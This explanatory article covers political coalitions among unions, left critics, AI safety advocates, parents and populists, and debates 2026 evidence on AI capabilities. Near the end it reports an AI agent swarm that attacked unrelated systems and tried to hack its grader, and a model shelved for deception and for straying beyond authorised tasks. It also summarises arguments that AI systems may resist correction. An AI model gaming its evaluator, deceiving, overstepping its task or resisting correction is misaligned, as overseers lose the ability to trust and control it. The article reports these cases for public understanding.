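# Political coalitions between labour, AI safety and other movements critical of AI

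## Which movements are critical of AI, and what does each want?

Several political movements want limits on the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). Trade unions fear for jobs and working conditions. Left-wing critics of the technology industry object to discrimination, surveillance and what some of them regard as a con. AI safety advocates fear that advanced systems could escape human control. Parents' organisations campaign against harm to children. Residents try to keep data centres (warehouses of computers that run AI) away from their homes. Populists on the American right distrust the power of big technology companies.

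The main disagreement among these groups is factual. Some think AI's abilities and prospects are overstated, while others think AI is improving so fast that the speed itself is the main danger. People on both sides can still want the same law, which is why they are discussed as possible allies. Most of the organising has taken place in the United States, with smaller counterparts in Britain and the rest of Europe.

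### Unions

The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, comprises 63 unions with nearly 15 million workers. When it launched its Workers First Initiative on AI in October 2025, the head of its Massachusetts branch warned of algorithms that set brutal production quotas, robots that threaten careers in every sector, and the loss of privacy at work and at home. The federation's demands mostly concern the workplace. In its statement of principles, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it asks for a say for workers from the research stage onward, protections that unions negotiate with employers, and enforcement strong enough to deter employers. ADMIN's *AFL-CIO Develops Worker-Centric Approach to AI* lists eight principles, starting with stronger labour rights and wider collective bargaining.

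Unions' language on AI hardened in 2026. In April the leaders of the AFL-CIO, the car workers' union and the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) stood beside Senator Bernie Sanders to denounce "AI oligarchs", as Axios reported in *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026). Sanders was gathering support for a moratorium (a temporary legal ban) on AI data centres. By October the AFL-CIO's president, Liz Shuler, was calling AI the biggest threat to jobs in a very long time, according to the Swedish labour magazine Arbetsvärlden's *Trump och facket krockar om AI inför mellanårsvalet* (2026). By contrast, the building trades, the construction unions whose members build data centres, are already profiting from the data-centre boom, as Hsu and Martin (2026) found in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI*.

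### Left critics and the AI ethics community

AI ethics is a community of researchers and advocates who work on harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions, surveillance and exploited labour. Its members are mostly academics and staff of small non-profits. They ask for fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability, and give particular weight to the experience of the people AI systems affect. One leading organisation is the Distributed AI Research Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded in 2021.

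A larger circle of left-wing writers and magazines surrounds this community. Many of them are capability sceptics, who think the technology does much less than its makers say. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* traces much of their vocabulary to Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "artificial intelligence" was marketing from its first use, in a funding proposal for a 1956 summer project.

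Ethics research overlaps with scepticism about AI's capabilities, but a person can do ethics research without being a sceptic. Many people on the left are not sceptics either. In California, TechEquity leads more than 40 left-leaning organisations. Its head says their shared agenda is based on the assumption that AI will profoundly affect society and the economy (Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*).

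### Safety advocates

Safety advocates worry chiefly about existential risk, the risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control over its future. They usually attribute this risk to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. Some warnings now come from inside the industry and concern the near future. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*).

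Many of these advocates came out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Its most influential funder, Coefficient Giving, draws mainly on the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, as Justen explains in *A guide to the AI tribes*. For years these advocates worked quietly in AI companies, think tanks and government offices. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes a newer wing that protests in the street. This wing includes PauseAI, which has American and British branches. In 2025, one campaigner held a week-long hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices.

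The AI safety movement's demands range from binding safety rules for companies with the most advanced ("frontier") models to a ban on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that organises open letters, is the best-known group with stricter demands. Some advocates see Anthropic as the best hope in the industry, while a PauseAI organiser told Transformer that every frontier company is in the same race to the bottom.

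### Child-welfare groups and local opposition

Child-welfare groups of parents, young people and professionals campaign against harm to minors from chatbots and other online products. Fairplay, a leading American group, and the youth-led groups Encode and Design It For Us want companies to have a legal duty of care, which would require them to protect young users from foreseeable harm. They also want age assurance, meaning checks on whether a user is a minor. Digital-rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation also want companies held to account, but they regard age checks as an identity checkpoint for the whole internet.

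Local opposition comes from residents and councils who try to stop, delay or set conditions on data centres. They worry about electricity bills, water, noise and land. The Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group in Virginia, is among the better-known organisations, but much of the activity consists of neighbours attending planning meetings. In a survey of 1,320 people by the Annenberg center in the summer of 2026, 61% of voters opposed a data centre near where they live and 14% supported one.

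### Right-wing populists and their religious allies

Populists on the American right fear that AI will displace workers, give vast power to a small elite and damage families and local communities, according to The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right*. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri is one of the most prominent. These populists would limit minors' access to chatbots and restrict data-centre construction. Their proposals on jobs are vaguer, since Republicans are not used to helping workers against employers.

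A group called Humans First presents itself as the voice of President Trump's base on AI. Its influence is unclear. People familiar with the administration told Axios that nobody in the group has access or influence in the White House (*AI scrambles the political map*, 2026), though these sources have their own reasons to say so.

Religious leaders often share these worries about work and the family, but not necessarily the politics. Pope Leo XIV said in 2025 that he chose his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the first industrial revolution, and that AI now raises new questions about human dignity, justice and labour.

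### Separate beginnings

AI safety and AI ethics both became formal fields from the mid-2010s (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026, *Studying People to Study AI*). Safety research began with the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Ethics research grew out of older studies of how algorithms affect society, and expanded as deployed systems caused visible harm. The two fields developed largely in parallel, with different methods and conferences.

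In 2021 Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published the paper that called language models "stochastic parrots" because they string words together plausibly without understanding them. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked all AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. Researchers who study AI's present harms were among the letter's sharpest critics. They argued that it focused on speculative risks and neglected the damage the industry was already doing. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas think this exchange made the tension between the two communities widely known.

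The other movements have their own dates:

- **Hollywood:** screenwriters went on strike in May 2023 and actors in July, with limits on AI among their demands.
- **Data centres:** in the Dutch town of Zeewolde a dispute over a Meta data centre came to a head in December 2021, when the council approved it; Meta dropped the plan in 2022. In Prince William County, Virginia, supervisors approved a 2,100-acre data-centre district in December 2023 over fierce local objections.
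- **Bereaved parents:** Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024 after her son's suicide. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, sued OpenAI in August 2025.

At the end of 2025, Transformer still found little cohesion among striking writers, communities protesting against data centres and researchers writing about superhuman AI.

### Six factions, and what the map leaves out

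A 2023 essay, *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, sorted the debate over AI into three camps. In November 2026 the Higher Ground Institute, an American organisation, published *The AI factions*, an updated field guide by its executive director, Gage (2026). It describes six camps, which include supporters of the industry as well as its critics.

Federal preemption is when a national law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. It matters because the states have passed most American AI rules. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them (Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, 2026). A super PAC is a US political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.

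| Faction | Position | Money or influence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tech Right | AI means abundance; regulation protects incumbents and helps China; one federal law should preempt the states | Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman |
| AI Safety | Advanced AI could be catastrophic, so frontier companies need binding rules now | Anthropic, which gave $40 million to one non-profit; its chief executive and researchers |
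| AI Populists | The problem is who controls AI, whatever the technology can do | Technology workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors |
| AI Ethics | Bias and discrimination are the urgent dangers | Influence, but no election spending |
| MAGA Populists | Children, jobs and communities need protection from Big Tech | Voters who turned against data centres; no super PAC of their own |
| Pragmatists | Workable law matters most | The wording of bills; no election spending |

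Gage's guide, *The AI Factions*, is useful for tracing money and for spotting when people use one word in several senses. Its September edition notes that "safety" means preventing extinction to safety advocates, preventing discrimination to the ethics community and protecting children to the populist right. "Moratorium" also refers to different things. Many critics of the industry want a moratorium on building data centres, while the industry's allies in Congress wanted one on state AI laws, which would have removed limits on the companies. "Existential" is not always used in its technical sense either. In 2025 a Californian union leader called unregulated AI an existential threat to "workers, the public and humanity", which may or may not include extinction.

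This scheme has no separate category for unions or child-welfare groups. Gage does report that the AFL-CIO has not united its member unions behind a single position: the building trades want construction work, the teachers' union helps fund an AI Populist super PAC, and the screen unions are fighting over consent and payment for training data.

More fundamentally, the categories do not sort people by what they expect AI to do. Gage says this about the AI Populists, whom she defines by the question of who has power. People in that camp can expect mass automation, as Shuler seems to. They can also agree with the writer Cory Doctorow that AI is "just a word guessing program", or with Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, whose book *The AI Con* (2025) says AI "is not going to replace your job" but will make it worse. People with these different expectations may want the same company broken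 up, but they would give very different advice to a worker who asked whether to retrain.

Randi Weingarten, president of the 1.8-million-member AFT, is the hardest to place in one movement, because she is a union leader, a safety advocate and a critic of AI finance. In the summer of 2025 her union wanted a "seat at the table" with the companies making AI for schools. By May 2026, Sparks (2026) reported, she was calling for restrictions on AI tools for students, much as child-welfare groups do. In September she said that warnings of rogue AI extinguishing humanity were no longer science fiction (VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*). On 1 December, in *We Must Keep Humans in Control*, Weingarten (2026) demanded an immediate pause on frontier systems that pose catastrophic or existential risks, and a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems modify and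 improve themselves. In the same essay she warned of an AI bubble that threatens teachers' pensions. These positions are consistent, because investors can overpay for a technology that is both real and dangerous.

### Three degrees of cooperation

Groups this different can cooperate at very different cost, and it helps to keep three degrees apart.

**Signing the same text** is the easiest way for these movements to cooperate, because a signature commits nobody to further work. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. It has 71,390 signatures. The AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed it alongside the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, according to *Prominent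 scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). The preamble lists dangers ranging from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to extinction, so people can sign because of one and ignore the rest. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to back an open letter on AI safety.

**Lobbying together for or against a bill** requires more agreement, because the groups have to settle on wording and decide which clauses to give up when a legislator wants a compromise. TechEquity's coalition in California works at this level, with a common agenda shared by labour, civil-rights, consumer and privacy groups.

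**Spending money or members' time on another group's demand** is the hardest test, because a union or campaign could always use its dues or volunteers for its own cause. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC funded partly by the AFT and partly by employees of AI companies, comes close. In September its largest single donor was an OpenAI employee who had given $200,000. But its donors share the aim of making AI companies' political money toxic, so it is not a clear case of one movement paying for another's priority. The AFT would provide a clear case if it put its organisers and dues behind a bill to enact the pause Weingarten has called for.

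## Why do many left critics say AI progress is overstated?

The technology industry's record accounts for much of the left's doubt about AI. Matt Bruenig, founder of the left-wing think tank People's Policy Project, thinks AI is more than autocomplete, but he told Transformer that the industry has a credibility problem because it spent the decade before chatbots fixated on blockchain and cryptocurrencies, which he considers useless for production. Company heads add to the doubt when they warn that their product might destroy the world and then keep building it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who has spent decades discussing advanced AI with left-leaning academics, said that people new to the subject see actions that do not match this belief.

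AI research has also disappointed before. Its repeated slumps in funding are known as "AI winters", and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus once wrote that all but a few diehards knew the field had failed. The New York literary magazine n+1 retold this history in an autumn 2025 essay, also available on Truthdig as *Large Language Muddle*.

Critics have drawn at least five different claims from these suspicions, and often run them together:

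1. Language models cannot, even in principle, understand anything.
2. Their abilities are small, and improvement will soon stall.
3. The investment in AI is a bubble.
4. AI makes jobs worse and does not replace them.
5. Talk of AI's power helps the companies that sell it.

A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the rest. The claims also need different evidence, and the events of 2026 have weakened some much more than others.

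### Understanding

Bender argues that training a language model on text alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning", however large the model grows. Such a model trains only on strings of words, which linguists call form. Meaning, in her account, is the connection between words and things outside language.

Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller illustrated the point in 2020 with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies tend to follow which messages, and begins to answer in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when the other islander meets an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it can't give useful advice because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

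The story combines a definition with a prediction. By definition, a system that has been trained only on words does not know what they mean. As Dan Kagan-Kans wrote in his essay for Transformer, the phrase "in principle" means that no improvement in the models could change this, so no test score could refute it. The prediction is that such a system will fail when it needs an answer nobody has written down.

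That prediction has not held up well. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI 2026, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). The proof exists in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step by rule, so it can't pass merely by sounding plausible. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room it takes to turn a needle around, in every dimension. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before. In November, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

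A defender of Bender can answer that mathematics is only the manipulation of symbols, so the octopus might be good at it. This is a fair reply, but it concedes a lot, since much paid work also consists of manipulating symbols. The premise is also dated, because developers now train models by reinforcement learning too, which rewards responses that succeed, such as a program that passes its tests. A model trained this way has had some feedback on whether its answers work, which the octopus never had. Whether that amounts to understanding remains an open philosophical question, and a poor guide to what the next model will be able to do.

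### What the systems can do

Other critics set aside the question of meaning and argue that AI systems do little. Doctorow has called AI "spicy autocomplete", although he has also called it "extremely interesting and impressive". n+1 described it as a "weak, narrow, crude machine" and argued that its improvement was already slowing with OpenAI's GPT-5 and would stall. Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, makes the most detailed case in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*. He argues that language models produce text without regard to whether it is true, so their errors are a permanent feature, and that AI agents, which are models with access to other software, often repeat and amplify those errors.

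AI progress did not stall. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tracks the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. This "time horizon" was about an hour in March 2025. According to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the best public models reached up to 27 hours by November 2026 on a new and harder set of tasks, and the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

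These measurements are rough. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In March she thought this much too cautious, because a new Anthropic model had already reached about 12 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra 2026). But the margin of error for that model ran from 5 hours to 66, and November's figure was close to her original guess, though on a different set of tasks. A time horizon also describes the length of task a model completes only half the time, and few employers would accept that failure rate from a worker. Even so, an increase from one hour to 27 in twenty months is hard to reconcile with a technology that has stopped improving.

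Scherer's best evidence on ability is now old. He cites a METR experiment in which AI tools made programmers 19% slower while they believed the tools had made them faster. The experiment used tools from early 2025, when the time horizon was about an hour, and those tools have since been replaced several times over. The programmers' misjudgement is still a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

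AI may even be speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range is about 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), where RSI means recursive self-improvement. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible readings.

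Sceptics have a stronger case on work that cannot be marked automatically. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can verify the result. It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear, such as in choosing a new line of research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

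The research group Epoch AI (2026) reached a similar result in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts, struggled to pick out the main findings and preferred their own output to better human work. Still, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 82%, and two Claude models matched a hired contractor at analysing a data centre.

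Scherer's point about truth is also partly right. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the world's leading models, guessed instead of declining to answer on 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. A month earlier, the firm had measured a rate of 4% for one of Google's Gemini 4 models. Such a large gap suggests that guessing depends heavily on how a company builds and trains its model, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every language model must guess by nature.

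The evidence no longer supports the general claim that AI's abilities are small. The narrower claim that models are much weaker at work that calls for judgement than at work a computer can check still holds, at least for now. People who buy models because they do well at checkable work may be disappointed when they use them for work that calls for judgement.

### The bubble

Doctorow made the financial case in June 2026 on Democracy Now!'s *How to Think About AI*, saying that the industry had spent $1.4 trillion on AI, half of it in the previous year, and took in at most $50 billion a year. He also argued that each new customer adds to the companies' losses, whereas each new user of the early web made it more profitable. At one point he compared the whole $1.4 trillion with a single year's revenue, but the previous year's spending alone, $700 billion, is still fourteen times $50 billion.

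Doctorow bases his version of the bubble argument on the technology's weakness. He told Gizmodo that if AI cannot do your job, its benefits cannot justify what companies have spent on it. This argument gets weaker as models become able to do more of the job.

Scherer makes a better argument, which does not depend on AI being weak. Many data centres are financed by loans that fall due within a few years. If AI transforms the economy in fifteen years and the loans mature in four, the borrowers can still default. Scherer adds that the eight most valuable American companies, all heavily invested in AI, account for nearly 40% of the value of the S&P 500 share index, so a crash would hurt many people who have never used a chatbot. The obvious precedent is the dot-com crash of 2000, when most of the companies failed even though the internet later became as important as their investors had hoped.

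Figures from November 2026 give some support to this worry. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. He called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large", so the spending on AI has had a clearer effect on the economy than its use has. Anthropic's flotation that autumn, which Newsroom America called a blockbuster, is evidence only of investors' enthusiasm, which would also be high in a bubble.

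The crash that n+1 predicted had not happened by early December 2026, though the magazine never gave a date. A crash is still a risk, and a critic who wants to warn pension savers about it, as Weingarten does, need not make any claims about what AI can or cannot do.

### Worse jobs or no jobs

Critics make two separate claims about jobs, that AI makes work worse and that it does not replace workers. Bender and Hanna make both in *The AI Con*. Doctorow gave the best-known version of the argument in a 2025 University of Washington lecture, *The Reverse-Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*. He argued that AI cannot do your job, but the people who sell it can still persuade your employer to fire you and install a system that does the work badly.

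His title comes from studies of automation. A centaur is a person assisted by a machine, such as a cyclist. A reverse centaur is a person who serves a machine and has to keep up with it. Doctorow's main example on Democracy Now! is a hospital that employs ten radiologists for $3 million a year. For another $1 million, it could buy a system that prompts them, a couple of times a day, to take a second look at a scan. Doctorow, who has had cancer himself, would welcome that. But he expects the system to be sold as a way to dismiss nine of the ten and save $2.7 million, leaving the last one to approve its reports at a hundred a minute. That radiologist would take the blame when the system missed a tumour.

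In a passage that Willison (2025) reproduced, Doctorow says the AI industry promises investors that employers will dismiss workers, keep half of their salaries and pay the other half to the AI company. His argument is about who controls the technology. He accepts that radiologists who choose their own tools may well choose AI, and says that those he hears from currently have enough market power to choose for themselves.

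There is decent evidence that employers use AI against their workers. Brian Merchant, a journalist whose book *Blood in the Machine* is a sympathetic history of the Luddites, has interviewed hundreds of workers affected by AI. *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026) presents him as seeing an old struggle over power, in which bosses use new technology to strip work of its skill and security. Scherer describes companies that blamed AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, a practice called "AI-washing", and others that quietly rehired the people they had dismissed or brought in gig workers. Doctorow's figure that Amazon's most automated warehouses have three times the injuries of other warehouses is weaker support, because it concerns machinery under management's control and has little to do with language models.

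The claim that AI will not replace anyone is much weaker. Scherer defends it by arguing that automation destroys jobs by raising output per worker, and that fears of mass unemployment are speculative because nobody can measure such a rise. Furman's figures suggest that the point about measurement is still roughly right. But a national average can stay flat while particular trades collapse, and even n+1, which is scornful of the technology, begins its essay with the threat of mass unemployment for copywriters, translators and illustrators. Programmers have the most reason to worry because computers can check their work, and a union could not keep a promise that their jobs were safe.

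### Who gains from the talk

In a newspaper column of March 2023 Merchant argued that the start-ups selling AI want people to fear it, and he discussed the column with Hendrix (2023), in *Is OpenAI Cultivating Fear to Sell AI?*. The argument has been a fixture on the left ever since. n+1 calls the word "intelligence" the sector's greatest feat of marketing, much as Bender does. (Some critics add that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, which is a different charge.)

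Scherer shows how people who dislike AI companies can still spread the companies' claims about how powerful AI is. In 2025 Senator Sanders published a report warning that AI could replace up to 97 million jobs within ten years. The number came mainly from ChatGPT, which Sanders's staff had asked to go through federal job descriptions and identify the most exposed occupations.

This is a good reason to check where a number comes from, but it doesn't show that the number is too high. Drug companies gain when people believe their drugs work, and some of the drugs do work. Since 2023, people outside the AI companies have done more of the measuring, and a proof checker's results don't depend on who owns shares in OpenAI. The suspicion is more reasonable for the estimate of faster progress at Anthropic, because the company controlled what the public could see and was selling its shares around the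 same time. Kagan-Kans also argues that the theory of a con leaves out the hundreds of millions of ordinary people who took up ChatGPT without a boss or an investor pushing them, which is hard to explain entirely as trickery.

### Four outcomes for ten radiologists

Doctorow has come close to saying that the dispute over AI's ability does not matter to workers. The introduction to *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI* (Doctorow, 2026) paraphrases him as saying that worrying about whether AI can do your job is a "blind alley". We can test this with his hospital example by varying whether the system can read scans as well as a radiologist and whether the hospital buys it to cut staff.

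| | Hospital buys it to cut staff | Hospital does not |
|---|---|---|
| **AI can do the job** | Nine radiologists lose their jobs. Patients get sound readings. The owners keep the savings unless somebody bargains for a share. | All ten keep their jobs, but managers can bring up the system at the next pay talks. Patients may miss out on a useful tool. |
| **AI cannot do the job** | Nine radiologists lose their jobs. The tenth approves reports too fast to check them and takes the blame for mistakes. Patients suffer. | Little changes, although managers can still make the threat if staff believe it. |

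Nine people are out of work in both of the left-hand boxes. The threat of replacement can hold down wages in the right-hand boxes too, and Scherer says that corporations already use that threat to impose heavier workloads and lower pay. A labour critique therefore does not depend on AI being weak. Kelly Hayes made the same point to Merchant in the interview *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, saying that a technology does not have to work particularly well to remake the world.

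But the question Doctorow dismisses still has some use, because workers need different remedies depending on whether the system works. If it fails, patients complain, insurers pay out, and the hospital may eventually have to hire its radiologists back, so a campaign about the quality of care stands a good chance. If it works, the radiologists need a share of the savings, shorter hours, long notice, or retraining for work that will last. A union that has prepared only for bad AI will then be left with an argument about patient safety that no longer applies.

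Some protections hold in either row because they do not depend on how well AI can do the work. For example, under the contract Hollywood writers won in 2023, studios cannot replace them with AI or require them to use it, and must pay the standard rate when writers choose to use it.

### The exchange of early 2026

Kagan-Kans made the dispute public in an essay for Transformer, which accused the left of largely refusing to engage with AI and ceding the subject to the right. As evidence, he quoted The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1, all describing language models as machines that predict or rearrange text and do not think. He compared this with conservative arguments about climate change twenty years ago. Carbon dioxide's 0.04% share of the atmosphere sounds too small to matter until you learn how the gas absorbs heat, and "it only predicts the next word" is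 misleading in the same way.

He thought the left doubts rapid progress because it listens to universities, where researchers are on average more sceptical. The most optimistic researchers, he said, tend to go into industry, partly because they need its computers. He expected the left's doubts to do political harm, because people who think the bubble will pop by itself see little reason to design a basic income or a treaty. He made exceptions for Sanders and several other politicians, who he said were doing better than the intellectuals.

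Merchant replied in his newsletter, also called Blood in the Machine, with *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He cited polls that routinely showed Americans more concerned than enthusiastic about AI, and coalitions that were fighting data centres across the country, often successfully. Bills to rein in AI had won majority support in states such as New York, Colorado and California, and the public had cheered the striking writers and actors. Merchant credited much of this to left and liberal criticism, though he allowed that the industry's chief executives had also caused a good deal of it. He suspected that the charge of ignorance was an attempt to change the terms of the debate. The games and culture site Aftermath was ruder and noted that Aaron Bastani, the British writer whom Kagan-Kans held up as a left-wing visionary of automation, did not seem keen on generative AI.

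Neither reply directly answers the original charge. Kagan-Kans was asking whether left-wing intellectuals are right about the technology, and Merchant answered that their side is popular. Both can be right, because a movement can win a zoning fight or a strike vote while misjudging what AI will do in three years. People who thought AI extremely powerful could equally have won most of the victories Merchant cites.

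Bracy wrote as an insider who mostly sided with the critics. She thought both camps were off base on whether AI is about to match human abilities in general, because politically "it doesn't really matter". She argued that AI is already changing society, so the left needs a programme for what it is now and for what it could become. She accepted Merchant's point about public opinion but gave more of the credit to the industry's "almost comically villainous" billionaires. She complained that the left talks about algorithmic bias and surveillance capitalism while the right talks about people's children, their marriages and the dignity of their work. She did not think anyone could tell a moving story about a technology after conceding that it was unimportant.

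Scherer disagrees with Bracy about tactics. He argues that a politician who accepts that transformation is imminent narrows the debate to what follows from that premise, which benefits the industry. He is partly right, since people who expect a revolution next year may hurry to subsidise it. But Scherer concedes that deference would make sense if the premise had merit. His tactical advice therefore depends on his view of the technology, and the past year has weakened that view. Bracy's advice is safer because it works whether or not AI stalls, provided that the programme contains remedies for both outcomes.

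### Fast progress, slow effects

One can also accept nearly all the evidence of AI's abilities and still doubt that it is about to transform society. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, known for their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025. They called AI "normal" to argue against treating it as a separate species, whether saviour or destroyer, not to suggest that its impact would be small.

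In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated the position with Rishi Bommasani when announcing a new research organisation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, but expect the pace of its effects to depend more on the speed of human and organisational change than on further progress in the models. Their chart plots how seriously people take AI's potential against how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capable model and a changed society. Many chief executives of AI companies score high on potential and low on bottlenecks, as when they predict a century of progress within a few years. Kapoor and his co-authors score high on both. They want deep institutional reform and a wide range of defences, with most attention to society's resilience, which they consider the most neglected.

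This view fits the mixed evidence of 2026 better than either "AI is a con" or "everything changes next year". Neither of those easily explains why models can prove famous conjectures while productivity gains are still too small to agree on, but we would expect both if hospitals, courts and schools take years to reorganise around a new tool. AI companies are a harder test of the view. A developer that uses its own models to build better ones doesn't have to persuade another institution to adopt them and has few established routines to change, so if bottlenecks are going to ease anywhere, they should ease there first. METR's estimate of doubled progress at Anthropic is a hint that they might.

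The position has not won over everyone on the sceptical side. Two weeks after the November statement, the education writer Audrey Watters gave a talk to a California State University series on AI, which she published as *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026). The word "normal" may concede too much for critics who want to keep AI out of classrooms altogether, because people seldom organise to refuse a technology they have agreed to call normal.

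## Why do safety advocates put rapid progress first, and does that crowd out present harms?

For safety advocates, the hint that AI has begun to speed up its own development matters more than any single test score. They think people need years to learn how to control very capable systems, and they doubt the industry will leave them that long. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI systems gain abilities faster than researchers find ways to control them.
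2. AI now does part of the research that produces better AI, which tends to widen the gap.
3. With a capable enough system, some mistakes could never be put right.
4. Researchers therefore have to solve the problem of control before such a system exists, and fast progress leaves them less time to do it.

Even someone who puts the chance of a permanent catastrophe at a few per cent can want more time to reduce that risk.

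### Control lags behind ability

It is hard to tell a machine exactly what we want. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, illustrate this with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found he could not eat. They add that a system pursuing almost any goal will do better if it stays switched on and has plenty of resources, which gives it a reason to resist people who try to correct it.

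Until recently most of this was theory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents, without being asked to, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe. He says milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

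In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the next month. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), cited a Wall Street Journal report of more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. One can fairly call this a success, since the tests caught the fault and OpenAI gave up a release. But a leading developer had still built a stronger model before it knew how to make it behave as intended. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and outsiders cannot easily tell how thoroughly it fixed the fault.

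### AI that speeds up AI research

The best evidence for the second step is METR's assessment of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment. The team based its estimate that progress had doubled in speed mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, where scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR tentatively guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

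The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and 1.1 would be barely worth mentioning. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

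Safety advocates worry most that the acceleration will compound. Suppose the speed of research doubles each time it makes what used to be a year's worth of progress. The first year's worth takes twelve months, the next six and the one after that three. However long the series runs, the total never exceeds twenty-four months, so progress becomes explosive within two years. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation of this kind from METR's findings implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz concluded that "we are running out of time", though he allowed that the estimates could be wrong or that research could hit a bottleneck.

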